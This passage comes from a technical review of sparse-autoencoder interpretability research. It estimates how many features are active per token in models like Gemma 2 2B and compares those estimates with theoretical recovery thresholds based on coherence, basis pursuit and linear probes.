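Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, counted latents by their estimated effect on the output. They compared Gemma Scope SAEs of different sizes on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 200 prompts. In the smallest SAE, 15,973 latents fired above a minimal frequency, and Sarkar and Deka set the threshold for influence so that 328 latents counted as influential. In an SAE with 64 times as many latents, 249,566 fired above the minimal frequency (15.6 times as many), but only 1,427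 met the same threshold for influence (4.35 times as many).

These are totals over many prompts, not counts for one token, and the figure of 328 results from the choice to count the top 2%. Averaging may also explain part of the slow growth. If a large SAE splits one latent into several that fire less often, each has a lower average effect and may fall below the threshold, even though their combined effect is the same. The participation ratio of the effects, which doesn't depend on a threshold, stayed near 280.

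Latents that stop firing may also show that activity is a matter of degree. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) finds that about 80% of latents that drop out of the active set have an encoder output near zero where they drop out, and few have a clearly negative one. An on-or-off count hides such gradual changes. However, we would also expect an output near zero if the feature were absent.

### The part that SAEs fail to rebuild

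The features that an SAE leaves out could change the count more than the weak latents it includes. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, modelled an activation as

x = Az + Dense(x)

where Dense(x) is anything that does not fit in a low-dimensional linear subspace, such as noise or non-linear features. An SAE's error then has three sources: features missing from its dictionary, mistakes in the features it did learn, and the dense component.

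To separate these sources, Engels and colleagues used a linear map to predict the error from the activation. The map can pick out missing features if they lie mostly in their own subspace, but it should not predict errors that come from the SAE's non-linear encoder. On SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, with L0 near 60, the predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the rest stayed about the same size.

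At least some of the error therefore seems to consist of features that a larger dictionary can learn. Later results in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) fit this explanation. Its SAEs for Gemma 2 9B were trained only on clinical text. On that text, they left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs did, and a linear map could predict less of that error.

The remaining error is harder to interpret. For the same layer, Shi and colleagues quote a fit by Engels and colleagues in which the unexplained fraction of the variance is

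0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

for a dictionary of n latents. This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 19% for an infinitely large dictionary. The 19% need not be a dense component, because all these SAEs use only about 60 latents per token. If feature strengths fell as i^(−0.68), the 60 strongest features would leave out about 19% of the squared length even if the SAE knew every direction. Carrying 90% would then take about 350 features. Nobody has measured such a law in Gemma, but it shows that a long list of weak features could produce the same floor.

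Engels and colleagues argue that the unpredictable part of the error is probably not a sparse sum of features. They trained a separate SAE on each part. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. The squared length of the unpredictable part was also harder to predict linearly from the activation, whereas a linear function can exactly predict the squared length of a sum of orthogonal on-or-off features. If feature i has unit direction aᵢ and always has strength sᵢ when active, the inner product of the activation with Σ sᵢaᵢ is the sum of sᵢ² over the active features, which equals the squared length.

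The differences between the two new SAEs are small, and one control weakens the argument. Engels and colleagues built synthetic activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at once, and simulated an SAE by leaving some features out. With no noise added, their method should have found no unpredictable error, but the amount it found varied with the number of features left out. They suspect that random directions are a poor substitute for real ones, and the method worked much better on data built from a trained SAE's latents. Still, the control suggests that a purely sparse sum with overlapping directions can appear to have another component.

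The unpredictable part raises the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size. A better method of choosing latents from the same dictionary barely reduced it. The unpredictable part could contain many small features, mistakes by the SAE, or a component that is not a sparse sum, but these tests cannot measure how much of each it contains.

### Parents, children and blocks

Even with exact sparsity, the count can differ between SAEs. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" have orthogonal directions a₁ and a₂, always have strength 1 when active, and "golden retriever" is active only when "dog" is. An SAE can use one latent for each, so that a golden retriever activates both. It can also give the second latent the direction a₁ + a₂ and switch off the first whenever the second is active. Both versions reconstruct every activation exactly. If 30% of inputs mention only other dogs and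 20% mention golden retrievers, the average count is 0.7 in the first version and 0.5 in the second.

Shi and colleagues review a proof by Chanin and colleagues that an L1 penalty favours the second version, which they call absorption. They also describe a case in Gemma 2 2B where a latent for words that begin with S did not fire on "short", but a latent for that particular word did. Removing the word's latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, and this effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent. So one active latent represented at least two properties. The counts under the two conventions differ by a larger factor for longer chains, such as animal, dog and golden retriever.

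SAE latents may often merge features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2. It explained 55% of their variance with about four parts per direction. If we counted those parts instead of the latents, the total could be up to four times as high. But Leask and colleagues tested only decoder weights, which does not show that the model uses the parts separately. Shi and colleagues say that merging is an error only relative to a chosen target, because the model itself may merge features that occur together.

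The count also depends on whether a multi-dimensional feature, such as the circle of months, counts as one feature or as several directions. An SAE may cover that circle with a separate direction for each month. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAE-like models that learn blocks of b directions and choose k whole blocks at a time. A block can use any combination of its directions, so the same activation has k active features if each block counts as one, or up to k × b if each direction is counted separately.

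Fel and colleagues used description length to choose between counting blocks and counting directions. Naming 16 active blocks out of 10,000 takes about 168 bits, whereas naming 48 active directions out of 30,000 takes about 511. But larger blocks need more bits for their coordinates. For DINOv3, a vision model, descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four directions. Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average. Fel and colleagues tested only vision models, but if this held for language models, counting directions would give roughly three times as many features as counting blocks.

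### Whether there is a definite number

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue most directly that a correct count exists. They found one in synthetic data, and they take the similar behaviour of SAEs for Gemma and Llama as a sign that those models have one too. Peng and colleagues support the idea with a theorem that fixes the smallest possible k for activations that meet its conditions. Both arguments start from activations that are exactly or nearly sparse.

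Engels and colleagues adopt a weaker hypothesis from Lewis Smith, in which only some features are linear directions. The sparse part of their model could still have a definite count, but the activation as a whole would not. Fel and colleagues work entirely with a stated error tolerance, which they take from the task. DINOv3's features still supported image classification when coarse rounding preserved only about 80% of their variance, but depth estimation required about 90%. By their method, a count has meaning only at a chosen level of error, though they don't argue that language models lack a definite number of active features.

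A definite number would be easiest to defend if feature strengths had a clear gap between active and inactive, because any cut-off within the gap would give the same count, as in the example with eleven equal strengths. SAE error scales smoothly with k in GPT-4, which gives no sign of such a gap, although variation between tokens could hide one. The architecture also gives little reason to expect exact zeros. Gemma and Llama use smooth activation functions, so a neuron that is nominally off usually still writes a small amount to the residual stream.

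A natural cut-off might be the strength a feature needs for the model to be able to read it. If features with strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3, … had random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the interference on a linear reading would have a standard deviation of about 0.027, roughly the strength of the 37th feature. Only the first nine features would exceed four standard deviations. A later layer that reads linearly could therefore use only a few of the features present, though one that decodes in several steps could use more.

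## The estimates set against the theoretical thresholds

The best available estimate for Gemma 2 2B is about 200 active features per token. This is four times the square root of the model's dimension d, but less than d/log d. The theorems also contain constants and powers of logarithms that, in models of this size, matter more than the difference between √d and d, so these comparisons don't show whether 200 features are too many for the square-root guarantees or few enough for the near-linear ones.

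### The thresholds in numbers

We calculated the figures in the table by putting the dimensions of three models into the formulas, using natural logarithms and setting every unspecified constant to 1. These figures are not results from the papers that proved the theorems.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 2,304 | 2,048 | 768 |
| d^(1/4) | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| √d | 48 | 45 | 28 |
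| d^(2/3) | 174 | 161 | 84 |
| d/ln d | 298 | 269 | 116 |
| d/(ln d)² | 38 | 35 | 17 |
| d/(ln d)⁶ | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate about 200 active features for both Gemma and Llama, which is more than four times √d. The L0 values people commonly choose for SAEs, from 30 to 100, fall on both sides of √d. GPT-2 small has no comparable estimate, but an L0 of 32 is already above √d for that model. Top-AFA's figure of about 2,000 is more than d/2, so if it were the true count, an activation could not determine its features.

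A near-linear threshold can be lower than √d. With a squared logarithm, it is lower for all three models and exceeds √d only when d is above about 5,500, slightly more than the dimension of the largest Gemma 3 model. With a cubed logarithm, it exceeds √d only when d is above about 24 million.

The comparison depends even on the base of the logarithm, which theorists rarely specify because changing it only changes the constant. With base 2, d/log d is 206 for Gemma and 186 for Llama, so an estimate of 200 would be just below the threshold for Gemma and just above it for Llama.

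Since these theorems concern growth with d, a proper comparison would need the true count for models of many widths. If the count grew in proportion to d, it would eventually pass any threshold proportional to √d. But Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B have nearly the same width, so we can't infer from their estimates how the count grows.

### The full conditions of two theorems

The theorem of Arora, Ge and Moitra is one of the main square-root results, but at this size it allows far fewer than √d active features. In its simplest version, k can be at most a small constant times the smaller of 1/(μ log d) and m^(2/5). For 32,768 latents, the second term is 64. The coherence μ of that many random directions in 2,304 dimensions is about 0.125, so the first term is about 1. Even with a constant of 1, the theorem would therefore cover only one active feature.

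In the version with stronger assumptions, the second term approaches √m, or 181, which is still below 200. A larger dictionary would solve this problem, since √m is 1,000 for a million features, but it would not help with the first term.

The near-linear theorem of Novikov and White is even further from covering Gemma. One of its error terms is proportional to

m · k · (ln d)⁴ / d²

and the theorem requires the total error to be below a small constant. With m = 32,768 and k = 200, this expression is about 4,400, and with k = 1 it is still 22. The bound on the algorithm's probability of failure includes the term 2N² exp(−k²/m), where N is the number of activations. This exceeds 1 for any N above 1, so the theorem promises nothing here. The algorithm itself might still work, because proofs of this kind often use generous bounds at every step.

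### The coherence of SAE decoders

Uniqueness results based on coherence have explicit constants, so we can apply them without guessing. An activation determines its features if k is below (1 + 1/μ)/2. The coherence of m directions in d dimensions can't be arbitrarily low. The Welch bound, which appears in *Learning Dictionaries with Bounded Self-Coherence* (2012), implies that

μ ≥ √( (m − d) / (d(m − 1)) )

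with equality only if all pairs of directions overlap equally. For 32,768 directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, μ is at least 0.020, so the condition can never certify more than 25 active features. The corresponding limits are 23 for Llama, and 14 for GPT-2 small with 12,288 directions.

Trained SAEs are much further from orthogonal than this. Lee and colleagues found that the coherence of released SAE decoders often exceeded √(20 ln m / d), a level that some dictionary of the same size is guaranteed to achieve. For 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, this level is 0.30. Nelson and colleagues note that SAE decoders often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, which bring the coherence close to its maximum of 1.

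The table shows the theoretical guarantees that would hold at each level of coherence for a dictionary of this size. The last column gives 1/μ² because a result by Wu and Yu, cited by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, shows that an overcomplete dictionary is locally identifiable for k up to a constant times 1/μ². Local identifiability means that the true dictionary can be distinguished from others close to it, but it doesn't provide a way to find the true dictionary from a distant starting point.

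| Dictionary | Coherence μ | Largest k with guaranteed uniqueness | 1/μ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| as spread out as possible | at least 0.020 | 25 | 2,480 |
| random directions | about 0.125 | 4 | 64 |
| at the level used by Lee and colleagues | 0.30 | 2 | 11 |
| with a nearly opposite pair | close to 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lemma that Lee and colleagues use proves that a dictionary with low coherence exists, but a model need not use that dictionary. Training could well give similar directions to "golden retriever" and "dog". The lemma therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the decoders are unreliable, which assumes that the coherence of the model's true dictionary does not exceed a level that the model's dimension permits.

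Coherence also depends on a single pair of directions out of 537 million. *Learning Dictionaries with Bounded Self-Coherence* warns that coherence can mislead when most overlaps are small. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) notes that a dictionary can contain closely aligned features as long as they do not fire on the same input. This helps with opposite pairs, because strengths are non-negative and only one of the two can match an activation. It helps less with two directions that overlap by 0.9, because a decoder must still determine which is present.

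Average overlaps are much closer to those of random directions. In the plots by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the mean absolute overlap is roughly 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.017 for random directions. But this average covers all pairs, most of which rarely fire together.

Nelson and colleagues measured overlap among latents that are likely to interact. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and k = 40 on Pythia-160M, a small model with 768 dimensions. For each activation, they took the 80 latents with the largest encoder outputs and summed each one's squared overlaps with the other 79. The average total was 0.183, compared with about 0.10 (79/768) for random directions. The typical overlap within these groups is therefore about 0.048, a third higher than the 0.036 expected by chance.

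Some of this overlap comes from SAE training and not from the activations. When Nelson and colleagues added a penalty on overlap to an SAE variant that allows negative strengths, the overlap measure fell from 0.183 to 0.114, while the reconstruction error rose only from 0.177 to 0.179. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 latents and k = 20 on Gemma 2 2B, and overlap fell steadily as they increased the penalty from zero. They then fine-tuned the model around each SAE, and its accuracy on grade-school maths problems did not change significantly. Because they changed the model too, this shows that Gemma can work with directions that overlap less, not that it originally did.

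*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) directly compares k with coherence. It measures μ, the largest overlap between directions in an SAE's decoder, and k, the number of latents used per activation, and reports that k is well within the theoretical limit of c/μ. But it does not specify the constant c, and any k satisfies the condition if c is large enough. It also uses the SAE's dictionary in place of the model's, on the grounds that the reconstruction error is low, but on synthetic data, SAEs with low error have often had the wrong dictionary.

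### Two hundred features in a known dictionary

Even if Gemma's dictionary were known, whether 200 active features could be recovered from an activation would depend on the decoder. The table assumes 32,768 random directions in 2,304 dimensions and active features of equal strength. Its last column describes a decoder that projects the activation onto every direction and keeps the k highest values, as a TopK encoder does if its encoder and decoder directions match.

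| k | k ln(m/k) | k² | Typical interference | Active features among the k highest readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 210 | 900 | 0.11 | 30 |
| 200 | 1,020 | 40,000 | 0.29 | about 138 |
| 1,000 | 3,490 | 1,000,000 | 0.66 | about 308 |

Basis pursuit needs a number of dimensions proportional to k ln(m/k), which is 1,020 at k = 200. Gemma therefore has enough dimensions if the constant of proportionality is below about 2.3, Llama if it is below 2.0, and GPT-2 small if it is below 0.75. The value of k ln(m/k) grows slowly with the dictionary size m, reaching 1,700 for a million features.

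The standard proof for basis pursuit is stricter, requiring the squared length of any combination of 2k directions to differ from the sum of its squared coefficients by less than about 41%. For a typical group of n random directions, the largest difference is close to 2√(n/d) + n/d, which is about 100% for 400 directions in Gemma's dimensions. With n = 2k, the difference is below 41% only when k is at most 41 for Gemma, 36 for Llama and 13 for GPT-2 small. The proof must also cover the worst groups, so the actual limits are lower. The largest k covered by the proof grows in proportion to d, but it is also below √d in these models.

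Reading features with linear probes is harder. At k = 200, the lower bound of Garg and colleagues does not apply, because it would require a permitted error above 35 and no feature strength exceeds 1. If it did apply, it would suggest tens of thousands of dimensions.

A short calculation fills the gap for these particular numbers. If every probe is scaled to read 1 on its own feature, the m × m matrix of all the probes' readings on all the features has ones on its diagonal and rank at most d. Its squared entries therefore add up to at least m²/d, so for at least one probe, the squared readings on other features add up to at least m/d − 1, or 13.2. However these are distributed, the absolute values of that probe's 200 largest readings on other features add up to at least 2.7, and the readings of one sign among them contribute at least 1.35.

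If that sign is positive, those features together produce a higher reading than the probe's own feature does alone. If it is negative, they outweigh the probe's feature and push the reading below zero. Either way, no threshold can separate the activations that contain the feature from those that don't. The same argument works for any k above about 120, whatever the directions and probes.

So if Gemma has 32,768 features, any 200 of which can be active together, its next layer can't read all of them reliably with single neurons. That may not be necessary, because typical interference is only 0.29 and some combinations of features never occur. If the overlaps in Gemma exceeded the random level by a third, as they do in the Pythia SAE, typical interference would be about 0.39.

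A TopK encoder makes the same kind of single linear reading. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) showed that if the dictionary is sufficiently incoherent, this reading identifies the active set exactly. When all strengths are equal, the reading is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ for an active feature and at most kμ for an inactive one, so the encoder is guaranteed to succeed if (2k − 1)μ is below 1. This is the same condition as for uniqueness, so in Gemma the guarantee holds for at most 25 active features. At k = 200, a learned encoder could improve on the 138 correct features in the table, since its directions need not match the decoder's, but it is not guaranteed to find all 200.

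### Which theorem could cover a real model

If Gemma had at most 30 active features, the count would be below √d. With favourable constants, it would fall within the limit in the square-root theorems, but their other assumptions would still have to hold.

Arora, Ge and Moitra assume that all features are about equally frequent, up to a constant factor. With 30 of 32,768 features active, the average feature fires on 0.09% of tokens. The most frequent latents in GPT-2 small fire on about 40%, more than 400 times the average. Arora, Ge and Moitra also assume that groups of features occur together at most a constant factor more often than they would by chance. If "golden retriever" fires only alongside "dog", and "dog" fires on one token in a thousand, the pair occurs a thousand times as often as chance predicts. Setting the constant to a thousand would formally satisfy the assumption but reduce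 the permitted k accordingly.

They also assume that strengths are independent and average to zero. Subtracting pairs of activations would bring the average to zero but raise the maximum count from 30 to 60, which is above Gemma's √d of 48. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) analyses autoencoders under a weaker assumption, which allows non-negative strengths and requires only that the strengths of any two features be uncorrelated within each possible active set. The analysis still assumes low coherence.

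Arora, Ge and Moitra have another theorem, which has the most realistic assumptions of those compared here. It requires neither independent strengths nor a zero average, and it lets a pair of features occur together up to d^ε times as often as by chance, for a small ε. However, it limits k to about d^(1/4 − ε/2), before a further reduction for coherence. With ε = 0.1, features in Gemma could occur together about twice as often as by chance, and k could be at most 5, which is the lowest limit from any of the theorems.

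At k = 30, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's algorithm that requires random active sets in only a small fraction of activations may be the most promising. But a language model's activations may not meet even that requirement. Even if we fed the model random strings of tokens, "golden retriever" would presumably still activate "dog", so the active sets would not be fully random.

At k = 200, the square-root theorems no longer help. That leaves the efficient algorithms for larger k, which need nearly random active sets and symmetric strengths. Novikov and White think symmetry is probably essential to their method. Subtracting one activation from another would make the strengths symmetric, but it would also raise k to 400, which is more than d/ln d.

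A count of 1,000 active features would be 43% of Gemma's dimensions, so only results that allow the count to be a constant fraction of the dimension d could apply. Sun, Qu and Wright's method does not allow superposition. Barak and colleagues' method covers only a small fraction and would take around 10²⁶ steps for Gemma.

Nelson and colleagues' theorem about agreement between SAEs has no explicit limit on k, but it assumes that for every latent, some pairs of activations share that latent and no other. A latent for golden retrievers that fires only alongside one for dogs violates this assumption. The theorem's guarantee also becomes tight only as the reconstruction error approaches zero, but the error on Pythia was 0.166 for activations scaled to length one.

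### What it means to fail a sufficient condition

Nearly all of these thresholds are sufficient conditions, so the method works if k is low enough and the other assumptions hold. If k is too high, the method may or may not work. Showing that recovery is impossible would require a necessary condition, and there are few of these. One is the limit of d/2 for arbitrary active sets, which is 1,152 for Gemma. The calculation with probes rules out perfect linear reading above about 120 features, but it doesn't rule out other decoders or linear reading that usually works.

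Some successes on synthetic data fall outside the guarantees. Nelson and colleagues generated activations from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at once, which is above √768 and more than ten times the coherence limit for random directions. A typical group of 80 of these directions changes some squared lengths by about 75%, while the standard proof for basis pursuit allows only 41%.

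They nevertheless trained SAEs with a reconstruction error of only 0.001, and the dictionaries from separate runs matched with an average cosine similarity of 0.999, so the SAEs had almost certainly found the true directions. These SAEs allowed negative strengths, penalized overlap and used a five-step encoder. Ordinary TopK SAEs reached a similarity of only 0.606, but the data had negative strengths, which a TopK latent can't represent.

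The same improvements did not carry over to Pythia-160M with k = 40. The similarity between dictionaries was 0.813 for TopK and 0.797 for the improved SAE. Two TopK runs agreed on about 23 of the 40 latents active on a typical token. Since the dimension, dictionary size and k were the same as in the synthetic test, some other property of real activations must have caused the difference. Possible causes include correlated features, unequal frequencies and structure that does not fit x = Az.

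The table compares three synthetic data sets with the estimate for Gemma.

| Data | d | True count k | k/√d | k/d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sanity Checks*, equally frequent features | 100 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.20 | TopK recovered 99.9% of features |
| Nelson and colleagues | 768 | 40 | 1.4 | 0.05 | separate runs of the best SAE nearly identical |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 768 | 34 | 1.2 | 0.04 | best F1 about 0.88 |
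| Gemma 2 2B, estimate | 2,304 | 200 | 4.2 | 0.09 | unknown |

If the difficulty for SAEs depends on k/√d, Gemma is harder than any of the three synthetic data sets, but if it depends on k/d, Gemma is easier than the *Sanity Checks* data, where TopK succeeded. We can't tell from these experiments which ratio matters, because all three have k within a factor of about two of √d. A more informative test would use synthetic data with about 2,304 dimensions and 200 active features, first with random active sets and then with realistic correlations.
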